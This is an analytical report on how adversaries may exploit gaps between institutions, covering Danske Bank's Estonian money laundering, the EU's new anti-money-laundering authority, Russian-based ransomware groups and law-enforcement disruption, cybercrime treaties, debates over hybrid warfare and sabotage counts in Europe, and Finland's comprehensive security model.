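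Some customers probably wanted to keep any one country from tracing their money, which is hard to do through a chain of companies in Britain, Cyprus and the British Virgin Islands. The employee's remark to the auditors suggests that the branch was helping to hide owners from the Russian authorities. Customers could do all this without knowing how the Danish and Estonian supervisors divided their duties. Danske's own staff were best placed to exploit that division. The bank reassured the Danish supervisor by pointing to the Estonian supervisor's apparent satisfaction, although some of the staff may have believed what they wrote.

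After the portfolio closed, much of its money may have moved to other Estonian banks, or to other departments of the branch, which kept some of the customers. At the end of 2014 the portfolio's customers held about €1 billion, or 40% of foreigners' deposits in Estonian banks, which implies a total of about €2.5 billion. A year later the portfolio had almost gone, but the total was still €2.4 billion. Versobank, a small Estonian bank, handled strikingly large cross-border payments between 2013 and 2016 and lost its licence in 2018. Foreign deposits in Estonia had halved to €1.2 billion by the end of 2017. But deposits are a poor guide to where the payments went, because customers who forward money the same day leave little in their accounts.

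### The new authority in Frankfurt

The EU has set up an Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in Frankfurt, which began work in July 2025 and took over the EBA's work on money laundering at the start of 2026. In 2027 it is due to choose about 40 high-risk financial firms that operate in at least six EU countries, which it will supervise directly from 2028. Its teams will include national officials and will be able to examine a bank's headquarters and foreign branches together. AMLA's small executive board, rather than the heads of national supervisors, will make decisions about these firms.

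A bank like Danske, with branches across northern Europe, could qualify for direct supervision by AMLA. A small bank like Versobank probably would not. Most banks will stay under national supervisors, with AMLA overseeing their work. AMLA can take over supervision of a firm from a national supervisor in exceptional cases, but someone must first identify those cases.

AMLA will not check whether banks have enough capital or prosecute anyone for laundering money. For the banks it supervises directly, the reform ends the division of anti-money-laundering supervision between countries, but that work remains separate from supervision of the banks' financial health. A Danish inspector who visits a branch to examine its loans will still have to report any suspicious customers to a different institution. AMLA also has no power over company registries outside the EU, including the British one where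 many of the Estonian branch's customers were registered.

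## Ransomware groups in countries that do not extradite

American prosecutors could punish Danske Bank because it needed access to dollars, but they have much less hold over a ransomware group in Russia. *Ransomware* is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. Many groups also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. The victims' own police want to arrest the people responsible but have no power to do so in Russia. The Russian police could arrest them but rarely do. This gap is like the one at sea, with Russia as the flag state. A flag state that ignores a broken cable may simply not care, but Russian officials seem to get something in return for leaving these groups alone.

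### A business spread across borders

Ransomware groups divide the work. A developer writes the software, and an *affiliate* rents it and carries out the attack, often after buying a way into the victim's network from an access seller. A negotiator bargains over the ransom, which victims nearly always pay in bitcoin, and a launderer turns it into money the others can spend.

The developers, access sellers, affiliates and launderers behind ransomware don't have to live in the same country, as recent arrests show. Israel arrested Rostislav Panev, who is accused of developing software for the LockBit group (Ynetnews' *Israeli-Russian hacker extradited to US over global ransomware attacks*). Italy arrested Aleksei Volkov, a Russian access seller whom an American court later sentenced to 81 months in prison (Help Net Security's *Russian initial access broker helped ransomware gangs extort millions*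 (2026)). Italy also extradited to the United States a Kazakh man whose team allegedly attacked American hospitals and schools as an affiliate (Help Net Security's *Suspected ransomware affiliate extradited to US over $500 million in extortion demands* (2026)). In June 2026 Georgia arrested the administrator of a laundering service that charged 3% to 10% to clean bitcoin within an hour (MGR Online's *11 ชาติร่วมปฏิบัติการสายฟ้าแลบ ทลายเครือข่าย ‘AudiA6’ สกัดฟอกเงินคริปโต 1.4 หมื่นล้านบาท* (2026)).

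### Where an investigation stops

If a ransomware group attacks a hospital in Ohio and its developer lives in St Petersburg, American investigators need Russia to provide evidence and to arrest and extradite the developer.

American investigators can ask Russia for evidence under a legal assistance treaty the two countries signed in 1999. But either country may refuse a request that it thinks would harm its security, and Western officials have long complained that Russia doesn't answer requests about hackers. Only Russian police can arrest a ransomware developer in Russia, and Article 61 of Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens.

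Russia's constitution bars it from extraditing its citizens, and France and Brazil also generally refuse to extradite theirs. A country that refuses is normally expected to try the suspect itself. Russian courts can try Russians for crimes committed abroad, so suspects avoid trial mainly because Russian authorities don't prosecute them. The lack of an extradition treaty between Russia and the United States doesn't by itself rule out extradition. Germany and Japan have no such treaty, yet in October 2026 Japan handed Germany a Russian suspected of developing software for the Qilin ransomware group, according to The Insider's *Japan extradites Russian man to Germany over role in Qilin ransomware group*.

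*Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks* (Nershi and Grossman, 2022) describes leaked messages from Conti, a large ransomware group based in Russia. In one exchange, Conti's leader, known as Stern, learned from a government insider that Russian police had reopened a case against the group at America's request. The insider assured him that nobody would investigate seriously, but advised him to lie low for at least ten days. German police have since named Stern as Vitalii Kovalev. *Dark Covenant 3.0*, an October 2025 report by the security company Recorded Future, found no sign of Russian action against him.

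The FBI therefore usually has to wait until suspects leave Russia (Lyngaas, 2024, *Russian man accused of being connected to multimillion-dollar ransomware gang is extradited*). German police got into the Qilin suspect's computer and found that he was planning a holiday in Japan, where officers arrested him. Investigators have identified three other leading members of Qilin but believe all three are in Russia.

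KillSec, a group within reach of European police, fared worse. It had been active for about two years when police seized its servers on 30 September 2026, arrested three people and searched eight properties in Greece, Romania, Spain and the UK (The Brussels Times' *EU police seize KillSec servers, uncover 500 successful ransomware attacks* (2026)). It had still carried out about 500 successful attacks by then. Police suspect that a 16-year-old led the group, so inexperience as well as geography may explain its fall.

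### Malware that avoids Russian computers

Many ransomware programs check a computer's language settings before they do any damage. Nershi and Grossman reproduce a list of 17 keyboard settings that made one malicious program shut down. The list included Russian, Belarusian, Kazakh, Armenian and most other official languages of the former Soviet Union. Large Russian-language criminal forums also forbid attacks on targets in Russia and its neighbours, and LockBit imposed a similar rule on its affiliates.

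The obvious explanation is that Russian police tolerate these groups as long as the victims are foreign. If so, this is better evidence of deliberate choice than anything in the Baltic or Danske Bank cases, because somebody had to program the malware to exclude certain victims, and the group gives up any ransom they might have paid.

The rule has other possible explanations. LockBit told affiliates that it existed because most of the group's members had grown up in the Soviet Union. Victims in poorer countries also tend to pay less. The list extends beyond countries that shelter hackers. It includes Ukrainian, although Ukraine has helped Western police arrest ransomware suspects. This still fits with fear of the police, because some group members lived in Ukraine. The list also includes Syrian Arabic, perhaps because an earlier group released free keys to Syrians in 2018 after a father pleaded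 for photographs of his dead sons. Fear of local police still seems the best explanation for most of the list, but groups may have copied some of it from one another out of habit.

The language checks show how criminals choose victims, but not how they choose where to live. Most were probably in Russia already. Nershi and Grossman point out that Russia and its neighbours train many skilled programmers but offer them few well-paid jobs. The hacker Alexsey Belan, however, fled to Russia for protection after a European country arrested him in 2013. Russia's security service, the FSB, recruited him for a break-in at Yahoo and let him profit from it.

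### What Russian officials get from it

The FSB also asked Conti to hack Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists looking into the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Conti's leaders agreed because they were "patriots". Nershi and Grossman conclude from such exchanges that the groups are independent businesses that occasionally do the government a favour and in return don't have to fear prosecution. The government can also deny responsibility for what they do.

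Recorded Future describes Russia as a "managed market", in which protection depends on how useful a criminal is to the state. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized servers and money belonging to Cryptex, an exchange that laundered ransoms. Within about a week, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests connected with Cryptex and a related payment service. They have pursued the leaders of the ransomware group Conti less vigorously. This fits Recorded Future's theory that Russia gives up its launderers and protects hackers who can help its spies.

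Bribery could produce a similar pattern. The leaked messages suggest that at least one senior member may have paid his contacts in the intelligence services, and a bribed official may protect a gang without orders from the Kremlin. Recorded Future itself treats the arrests and leaks as indications, not proof, of what the state wants. Victims suffer the same harm either way, but foreign pressure on Moscow is less likely to work if Moscow doesn't fully control who gets protection.

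### Attacks before elections

Nershi and Grossman also looked for signs that the choice of victims served Russian political aims. They gathered the names of 4,194 victims from websites where groups publish stolen data, covering May 2019 to May 2022. Groups based in Russia had attacked 46% of them. They counted daily attacks in six democracies and compared the months before national elections with other times. In the three months before an election, Russia-based groups carried out about 0.4 more attacks a day in the country that was voting. The increase for other groups was not statistically significant.

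Nershi and Grossman describe the rise as a 42% higher chance of an attack, but their model predicts the number of attacks, so the result means roughly two extra attacks every five days. When they analyzed only whether any attack occurred on a given day, the chance rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The contrast between the groups is also weaker than it looks, because the estimated rise in the last month before an election was 0.27 attacks a day for Russia-based groups and 0.21 for the others, though the second estimate was so imprecise that it could easily be due to chance.

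There were also only five elections, none of them in Britain. Germany and Canada voted within a week of each other. Italy's was a presidential election, in which only members of parliament and regional delegates vote, so there was little apparent reason to frighten the Italian public beforehand.

Attacks on banks, media and energy companies fell, though we might expect them to rise if Russia wanted to cause chaos. Attacks on government bodies rose slightly, and most of the increase was in other industries. Nershi and Grossman suggest that hackers may do election work for the Russian government and then reuse the break-in methods to make money. That would be further evidence of close ties between the hackers and the government, but the election figures are too fragile to add much to the evidence from the leaked messages.

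### Colonial Pipeline and the REvil arrests

On 7 May 2021 a group called DarkSide locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution, and drivers who feared a shortage emptied petrol stations across the south-east. Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. President Joe Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had some responsibility to deal with criminals on its territory.

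DarkSide said it only wanted money and would check its affiliates' targets in future. It announced within a week that it was closing, and several criminal forums banned advertisements for ransomware. The attack had become a matter for the president and not just the FBI, and the criminals seem to have realised that this made them less safe at home.

Other groups carried on. REvil, also based largely in Russia, attacked the meat company JBS at the end of May and the software firm Kaseya in July. At a summit in Geneva in June, Biden raised ransomware with Vladimir Putin and gave him a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits. He raised ransomware again by telephone after the Kaseya attack.

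On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had raided 25 addresses and detained 14 members of REvil at America's request. An American official said that one of them was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline. Many observers thought Russia made the arrests to gain leverage before it invaded Ukraine six weeks later. That spring, Russian officials said Washington had closed the channel the two governments used to discuss cybercrime.

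Eight of the men went on trial. In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years, according to The Record's *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison*. The other four received five years in June 2025, but the court released them immediately for time already served. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) reports that the second case concerned stolen card data, not REvil's best-known attacks. By contrast, Poland arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian member of REvil, in 2021 and sent him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to 13 years and seven months for his part in the ransomware attacks.

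The arrests show that Russia can act against these groups when it wants to. CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members* reports that most victims of the four men released in 2025 were American, so Russia could use its laws against suspects even when their victims were foreign. The end of cooperation may have deprived Russian prosecutors of evidence about the ransomware attacks, but they were not eager to collect it before 2021 either.

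### Disruption without arrest

Since arrests are so difficult, police can do little about the chance of punishment. They try instead to make ransomware less profitable, which reduces the attacker's gain *B* in the choice model. They started with the Colonial ransom, which the FBI traced through the public record of bitcoin transactions. A month after the attack, the FBI recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin.

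The most elaborate attempt was against LockBit. In February 2024 British, American and other police took over its website and used it to publish information about the group. They found that LockBit had kept the data of victims who had paid to have it deleted, which gave future victims less reason to pay. In May they named its alleged leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who remains free. Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on him, so a company that pays LockBit now risks breaking the law. Britain's National Crime Agency said that LockBit's monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73% and that its active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69, though the agency was judging its own operation. LockBit was back online within days and released a new version of its software in September 2025.

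Disruption can also make a group more reckless. In December 2023 the FBI seized the websites of ALPHV, another large group, whose administrator then lifted a ban on attacking hospitals. In February 2024 an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the United States. The company paid $22 million, and ALPHV's leaders apparently kept the affiliate's share and closed the group.

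Operation Endgame, which European and American police began in May 2024, targets the software that criminals use to first get into networks. In June 2026 it took down 326 servers (Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026)). Police took down another 235 in November, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). Of these 235 servers, 102 belonged to StealC, a password-stealing program that police had already attacked in June. Police also hit two other programs, Bumblebee and TrickBot, in both 2024 and 2025, according to Lawfare. Recorded Future (2026) found that new programs replaced some of the ones Endgame disrupted, so criminals seem to have switched to new tools.

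Endgame doesn't seem to have made access to victims' networks scarce, since a shortage should have raised prices. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. But much of the access now for sale is of poor quality, so good access may have become harder to find.

Data on ransom payments are more encouraging. The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, counts ransoms in the reports that American financial institutions file about suspicious transactions. Chainalysis, a private company, traces payments worldwide to cryptocurrency accounts that it links to criminals.

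| Year | FinCEN: payments | FinCEN: incidents | Chainalysis: payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $1.1 billion | 1,512 | $1.1 billion at first count |
| 2024 | $734 million | 1,476 | $813 million at first, later $892 million |
| 2025 | – | – | $820 million at first, expected to reach $900 million |

FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) links the fall in 2024 to the operations against ALPHV and LockBit. The timing fits, but the size of the fall is uncertain. FinCEN stopped collecting reports on 1 February 2025, so banks had only weeks to report an attack from December 2024 but much longer to report one from 2023. Its totals also include attempted payments and can count some transactions twice. FinCEN's and Chainalysis's figures for 2023 are almost the same, although Chainalysis covers the whole world, which suggests that FinCEN's figure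 is too high, Chainalysis's is too low, or both.

The number of attacks that criminals claimed rose by 50% in 2025. Chainalysis estimates that 28% of victims paid, down from about 64% in 2024 according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The claims of attacks come largely from the groups' own websites, and some groups repost old victims or other groups' victims to look busier. If the payment rate depends on these claims, the true rate is higher. Police work doesn't explain the whole decline in payment, because victims have become better at restoring their own systems and regulators discourage payment.

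Early figures for 2026 are based on victims rather than money. The security company Check Point estimates that ten groups accounted for 71% of victims in the first quarter, according to MGR Online. Chainalysis had described 2025 as a year in which police action scattered the business among many small groups. If both are right, the business had become concentrated again by early 2026.

### The Budapest and Hanoi conventions

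The main treaty on cybercrime is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. About 80 countries have joined. Members must outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud, preserve data quickly when another member asks, and run a 24-hour contact point. A member that refuses to extradite a suspect because he is its citizen must, if asked, pass the case to its own prosecutors.

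Russia never joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. It objected mainly to Article 32, which lets police obtain data stored in another member country without asking that country's government, if someone with the right to release the data agrees. Russia campaigned for a United Nations treaty instead, and the General Assembly adopted one in December 2024. More than 60 countries, including Russia and Britain but not the United States, signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect after 40 countries have ratified it.

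The new treaty could speed up requests to countries outside the Budapest system. It also requires countries to prosecute citizens they won't extradite, but that is unlikely to change much in Russia. Russia and the United States already belong to a 2000 UN convention on organised crime with a similar duty. A government can comply by sending the file to its prosecutors, who may then decide there isn't enough evidence.

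Human rights groups object that the Hanoi treaty covers far more than hacking. Governments can use it to request electronic evidence about any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the crime involved no computer. In some countries, such crimes include criticising the ruler or having a same-sex relationship. Security researchers also worry that they could be prosecuted for testing systems without permission, because the treaty doesn't oblige governments to exempt them.

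The treaty's defenders reply that a government may refuse a request if it suspects political persecution, and that Iran tried to remove some of the human rights safeguards during the negotiations and lost the vote. But the right to refuse only helps if the government holding the data is willing to refuse, so two governments that both jail their critics could use the treaty to help each other.

For ransomware, the treaty may matter most in countries that Russian suspects visit, where it could give police a clearer basis for arresting them. But Japan arrested and handed over the Qilin suspect without an extradition treaty.

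## Whether hybrid warfare is a deliberate strategy

Leaked messages and code show which victims ransomware groups avoid. States rarely leave such evidence, so people who believe that Russia or China looks for seams between institutions have often relied on what Russian and Chinese officers publish. At least twice, Western readers have mistaken one of these publications for a plan of attack.

### How the idea spread

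In 1999 two Chinese air force colonels, Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, published *Unrestricted Warfare*. They argued that a country weaker than the United States could combine military force with attacks on its opponent's currency, computer networks and legal position. Such a combination would strain the seams between institutions, because central banks, telephone companies and armies don't usually plan a defence together. Qiao and Wang were contributing to a debate among officers and had no power to set Chinese policy, although a 2002 English edition carried the subtitle *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*.

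"Hybrid warfare" originally had a narrower meaning. Frank Hoffman, a researcher working for the US Marine Corps, popularized the term in 2007, using Hezbollah's 2006 war with Israel as his main example. In his account, a war was hybrid when regular troops, guerrillas, terrorists and criminals fought as a single force on the same battlefield. He wanted the Marines to stop preparing for regular and irregular wars as if they were separate.

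After Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea in 2014, NATO leaders broadened the term to cover any closely coordinated mix of military, paramilitary and civilian measures, open or secret. Later NATO publications added surprise and ambiguity to the definition. By July 2014, "hybrid" had come to mean roughly what Russia had done in Ukraine, and Hoffman pointed out that month that his own concept did not cover economic pressure, front organisations or false news.

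### The "Gerasimov doctrine"

Many people also came to believe that Russia had written the method down. In February 2013 General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, published an article in the *Military-Industrial Courier*, a little-known Russian defence paper. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The story of General Gerasimov* (2023) quotes his remarks that "Wars are no longer declared" and that even a prosperous state can collapse into civil war within months.

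Gerasimov was mainly describing what he thought Western governments were doing. His examples were the Arab Spring and the "colour revolutions", the mass protests that brought down several governments in the former Soviet Union. He regarded these as American operations. According to the Internet Governance Project, he was asking Russian military scholars to help the army understand them.

Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russian security, posted a partial translation of Gerasimov's text on his blog in July 2014. Automatic Ballpoint's *There is no 'new way of war'* (2018) quotes him as saying that he wanted "a snappy title" and chose "The 'Gerasimov Doctrine' and Russian Non-Linear War". He warned in the post that it was not a doctrine, but newspapers and even Western military documents took up the phrase. He publicly apologised for it in March 2018. In Berlin Policy Journal's *The Gerasimov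 Doctrine*, he explains that a doctrine, in the Russian sense, sets out the wars the country expects to fight and determines which weapons it buys. Gerasimov's text did neither, and Galeotti doubts that the general wrote it. *The Russian Concept of New Generation or Non-linear Warfare* (Petraitis, 2024) still treats the doctrine as real and in daily use.

Gerasimov's article is not purely defensive. A general who describes an enemy's methods as highly effective may well want to use them, and Gerasimov also wrote that every opponent has weak points. But he gave no plan for exploiting divisions between Western institutions, so the article does not show that Russia looks for those divisions.

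### What the critics say

Some historians object that nothing about hybrid warfare is new. Williamson Murray and Peter Mansoor collected examples of armies and irregulars fighting side by side from ancient Rome onwards. Kevin Riehle, who studies intelligence at Brunel University London, sees the recent sabotage in Europe as a return to Soviet practice. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* accepts that the basic approach is as old as war, but argues that the internet has provided new tools and that nuclear weapons and trade have made open war less attractive.

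The age of a practice is weak evidence of whether anyone chose it deliberately, and one of the better pieces of evidence of intent is itself old. *Russia's Shadow War Against the West*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a KGB analysis of *active measures*, the Soviet term for covert political operations. The KGB's analysts thought these measures were valuable mainly because the information was hard to check and its real source hard to identify. They were writing about disinformation, not arson, but they clearly understood that slow attribution helps the attacker.

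Critics also complain that the terms are too broad to exclude anything. Bettina Renz, who studies the Russian military, has argued that "hybrid warfare" explains little about what Russia wants, and that the approach succeeded in Crimea because conditions were unusually favourable. Donald Stoker and Craig Whiteside, who have taught for the US Naval War College, object that "hybrid war" and "grey zone" blur the line between war and peace. *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* concedes that the grey-zone concept becomes useless if it covers both Chinese pressure at sea and the Islamic State's conquests. It recommends a narrower definition by the American analyst Michael Mazarr, under which a grey-zone campaign aims to modify rather than destroy the international order, proceeds gradually and coercively, and uses unconventional tools.

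Mazarr's definition excludes the Islamic State and makes the term less vague, but an investigator still has to establish intent before applying the term to an incident such as a broken cable.

Chiara Libiseller, a scholar of war studies, describes hybrid warfare as an academic fashion. Scholars barely used the term before 2014, then adopted it in large numbers once NATO had. She attributes this partly to research funding, but more to scholars following NATO and each other. An idea can spread for poor reasons and still be right, and the warehouse fires happened regardless of what they were called. Libiseller accepts that the term drew attention to real changes, such as the faster spread of false stories online.

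Her more serious criticism is that scholars inferred Russia's aims from the effects of its actions on the West. Observers can easily make the same mistake about seams between institutions. When a slow response helps the attacker, they conclude that the attacker had counted on the delay.

Michael Kofman and Matthew Rojansky argued in 2015 that Western analysts had mistaken Russian opportunism for a plan, and that Russia had improvised in Ukraine, trying one method after another as circumstances changed. Galeotti likewise thinks the Kremlin has only a broad vision, and that most Russian interference in the West reflects the interests and imagination of individual agents. CSIS disagrees and describes decisions as centralised in the Kremlin, where a committee approves violent operations. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a think tank in London, thinks the Kremlin probably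 sets priorities and leaves the spy services to run the operations, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year*.

Opportunists can still end up at seams. Suppose a spy service lets its officers try many kinds of attack and repeats only those that don't provoke a strong response. After a few years it will be operating largely at seams, even if nobody has studied its opponents' laws. At first this would be luck, but it becomes seam-seeking once somebody works out why certain attacks go unanswered and chooses more of them for that reason.

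### What the sabotage counts measure

Several organisations count hostile acts in Europe that they attribute to Russia. Their totals differ widely because they count different things.

CSIS covers attacks and plots that had, or were meant to have, physical effects, and requires at least three credible sources for Russian involvement. It leaves out disinformation and most cyber attacks. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, which works with the think tank GLOBSEC, includes only operations that it can "confidently" attribute to Moscow, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026). The Associated Press (AP) relies on what Western officials say. IISS has the broadest criteria. According to LB.ua's summary, its November 2026 report includes influence campaigns, drone reconnaissance and migration pressure.

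| Source | Period | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2022 to 2024 | 49 (3 in 2022, 12 in 2023, 34 in 2024) |
| ICCT and GLOBSEC | February 2022 to early 2026 | 151 |
| AP | Since 2022 | About 200 |
| IISS | January 2022 to September 2026 | About 280, adding up rounded national figures |

The sources that give yearly trends agree that sabotage rose steeply up to 2024. bne IntelliNews' *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says* (2026) reports a rise similar to the one CSIS found. The sources differ on what happened next. Seth Jones, the director of the CSIS project, found only four incidents in the first half of 2025, according to Small Wars Journal. IISS counted 55 between November 2024 and March 2025.

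IISS reported a 16% rise in sabotage in the twelve months to September 2026. Arson attacks doubled from 7 to 14, and their share of all recorded incidents rose from 7% to 16%. These figures imply that the total number of incidents fell from about 100 to about 90, even though sabotage increased. Other activity, such as reconnaissance, declined.

The choice of targets mostly reflects the war in Ukraine. In the CSIS data, transport and government targets each made up 27% of attacks, and infrastructure and industry 21% each. In the latest year of IISS data, 28% of incidents affected the defence industry, 22% transport and 7% energy. Many of the targets helped to supply Ukraine, and ICCT considers support for Ukraine the main reason some countries suffer more attacks than others. That support may explain why Russia would attack a Polish railway, but it does not show whether Russia chose a method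 that the police and army would each leave to the other.

Some of the entries are doubtful. CSIS lists the *Vezhen*'s cable break among Russian attacks, although Swedish prosecutors had judged it an accident. It also lists an explosion at a BAE Systems arms factory in Wales, but later added that the company had found no evidence of sabotage. Differences in coding can also change how many incidents each country appears to have. ICCT attributes 15 incidents in Germany to Russia, while IISS counts about 59. CSIS treated the absence of attacks in Serbia and Hungary as a sign that Moscow chose its locations deliberately, but IISS, which uses broader rules and covers a longer period, lists about six incidents in Serbia.

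A bigger problem for the study of seams is that researchers can only count incidents that somebody noticed and traced. Of the 41 cases ICCT added in its latest update, it found 29 only in retrospect, according to Sofokleous10 (2026). German authorities recorded 320 suspected acts of sabotage in 2025, but investigators have confidently attributed very few to Russia.

Seams make this problem worse. Suppose saboteurs carry out 50 attacks in places where one agency is clearly in charge and 50 at seams. If investigators trace 60% of the first group but only 20% of the second, a database of traced attacks will list 30 from the first group and 10 from the second. Attackers would then appear to avoid seams, even though they targeted both kinds of place equally.

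The drone sightings of 2024 to 2026 may be an example. When IISS published *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe*, no European government had publicly attributed a sighting to Russia. Officials told IISS that this was partly because each government concentrated on its own response instead of comparing incidents across Europe. Without such comparisons, real Russian flights would be missing from any dataset that requires firm attribution. Publicity can cause the opposite error, because people who have read about Russian drones are more likely to report a hobbyist's drone. Il Foglio's *Putin's unconventional war against Europe* (2026) notes that IISS does not blame Russia for every sighting.

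### Four signs of deliberate choice

Since the counts can't show whether attackers look for seams, we need other evidence. Four signs would make deliberate choice more likely.

The most direct evidence of a deliberate strategy is an instruction that names the seam. A planner might tell troops to attack where two divisions meet, or tell a captain to stay outside territorial waters because the coast guard can't board him there. General remarks about the line between war and peace are not enough to show intent, and neither are a rival's opinions. Norwegian intelligence said in 2024 that Russia would hide its part in any sabotage to avoid triggering NATO's Article 5. This is plausible, but it is a Norwegian judgement about Russian thinking. *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* similarly asserts that adversaries understand the "bureaucratic seams" between the State Department and the Pentagon, and presents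 this as obvious.

An attacker may also give up some effectiveness to stay within the seam. Russia's spy services now rely heavily on amateurs they recruit online, and the head of Britain's MI5 has said that this makes their operations less professional and easier to disrupt. Russia may have accepted clumsier agents in return for deniability, or it may have had few professionals left to send after Western governments expelled more than 750 Russian diplomats and intelligence officers between February 2022 and October 2024.

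The location of attacks is evidence of a deliberate strategy if they occur at seams more often than chance or some ordinary reason would explain. For Baltic cables, the right comparison is with the places where shipping routes cross cables, not with the sea as a whole. When the seam is a threshold, its "location" is a level of force rather than a place.

Finally, attacks may move when the seam closes. IISS recorded 42 incidents in the Nordic countries from 2022 to September 2026, but only three in the last twelve months. NATO's Baltic patrols may not explain the drop, because the 42 incidents involved drones and migrants as well as cables, and ICCT and GLOBSEC suggest that Russia may have left some of its work in Scandinavia to Iran.

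The scores below are our own judgement. "Yes" means there is good evidence of the sign, "partly" means the evidence is mixed, and "no" means the evidence is against it.

| Case and seam | Instructions | Cost | Location | Movement | Deliberate choice of the seam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950: space between the two UN commands | No | No | No | Not known | Unlikely |
| Korea, 1950: boundaries between smaller units | Not known | Not known | Partly | Not known | Possible |
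| Leyte Gulf, 1944: two American fleets | No | No | No | Not known | Unlikely |
| El Alamein, 1942: boundary between Germans and Italians | Yes | Not known | Partly | Partly | Likely |
| Boundaries between US regional commands | Not known | Not known | No | Not known | Not known |
| South China Sea: threshold of armed attack | Not known | Partly | Partly | Partly | Likely |
| Baltic cables: limited jurisdiction in the EEZ | Not known | Not known | No | Not known | Unlikely for the *Eagle S*, not known for the *Fitburg* |
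| Sabotage in Europe: threshold of Article 5 | Not known | Partly | Partly | Not known | Likely |
| Division between NATO and the EU | Not known | Not known | No | Not known | Unlikely |
| Belarus border: duties to asylum seekers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not known | Likely |
| Danske Bank: supervision split between Denmark and Estonia | Not known | No | No | No | Unlikely |
| Ransomware: foreign police without power in Russia | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Very likely |

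Several scores could reasonably be different. At El Alamein, Montgomery may have cared only about reaching the Italians. Lukashenko's public threat about migrants comes close to an instruction, but he did not mention asylum law. Chinese crews held their fire at Second Thomas Shoal, but they may only have been following normal coast guard rules on firearms.

Ransomware probably scores highest partly because somebody leaked the criminals' messages and researchers could read their code. China may have equally explicit orders for its coast guard, but outsiders can't read them. The "not known" entries are therefore weak evidence against deliberate choice, especially for states that keep their archives closed.

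In the cases since 1945 where deliberate choice looks likely, an outsider could easily see the seam. Anyone can read a defence treaty or learn that American police can't make arrests in Russia, but the division of duties between the Danish and Estonian bank supervisors was obscure even to some of the people involved. We should therefore expect deliberate choice mainly at well-known seams. However, there are few cases, and observers can also more easily suspect a motive when a seam is well known.

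Movement is the sign with the least evidence, because seams rarely close while everything else stays the same. The Finnish appeal ruling on the *Eagle S* could provide a test if it stands. If ships then dragged anchors less often in the Gulf of Finland and more often off countries whose courts had not claimed such jurisdiction, while shipping traffic stayed much the same, that would be good evidence that someone was choosing places where prosecution was difficult. Fewer cable breaks near Finland, without a rise elsewhere, would be weaker evidence, because crews might have become more careful.

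## Finland's system for joining civilian and military authorities

Governments can narrow the seams between their institutions without knowing whether an adversary is targeting them, because storms and accidents also require departments to work together. Finland has tried this for longer than most countries. It has a long border with Russia and had no military allies until it joined NATO in 2023, so its planners assumed that in a war the army would depend on civilian hospitals, lorries and power stations. They later applied the same thinking to epidemics, cyber attacks and power cuts. In the resulting system, which Finns call *comprehensive security*, public authorities, companies, voluntary organisations and citizens share the work of keeping society running.

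### Who leads

The Finnish Government's *Security Strategy for Society* (2025) lists seven vital functions, such as defence, internal security and the economy, and divides the work of protecting them into 56 tasks. For most tasks, it names a ministry to coordinate the work and report on it. The Interior Ministry coordinates border security, for example, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment coordinates energy supply. The list mainly helps where responsibilities overlap, because agencies have less excuse to wait for each other when everyone knows which one leads.

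During an incident, the *competent authority* stays in charge and other bodies support it. The competent authority is whichever body has the legal power to deal with the matter on an ordinary day. If a ferry catches fire, the people who run sea rescues every week also run this one, even if the navy sends ships. This makes thresholds matter less, because responsibility doesn't have to change hands just when things get worse. These duties come from legislation, and the strategy collects them in one document, now in its fifth edition since 2003.

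The Security Committee, which prepares the strategy, has 20 members and four experts and meets about once a month. Its members include the heads of the Border Guard, Customs and the security intelligence service. Every ministry also has a preparedness manager, full-time or part-time, who assists its most senior civil servant. The Committee has no command authority. In an emergency it acts only as a specialist body, according to its *Operation and responsibilities*. It can find overlaps in advance and get ministries to settle them, but it meets too rarely to be much help during an incident such as a ship dragging its anchor.

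### Putting the information together

The Government Situation Centre in the Prime Minister's Office works around the clock to bring together information that would otherwise be split between authorities. Ministries and agencies must tell it about accidents and threats in their fields, and it can receive secret information, with some exceptions. At sea, the navy, the Border Guard and the transport authorities have shared surveillance data since the 1990s, so each can see ships that another has detected. The police, Customs and the Border Guard pool intelligence on crime.

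Like America's database of violent crimes, the system depends on somebody recognising that an event is worth reporting. Much of the information comes from private companies, which own most of the critical infrastructure. The government plans to require other critical organisations to report too.

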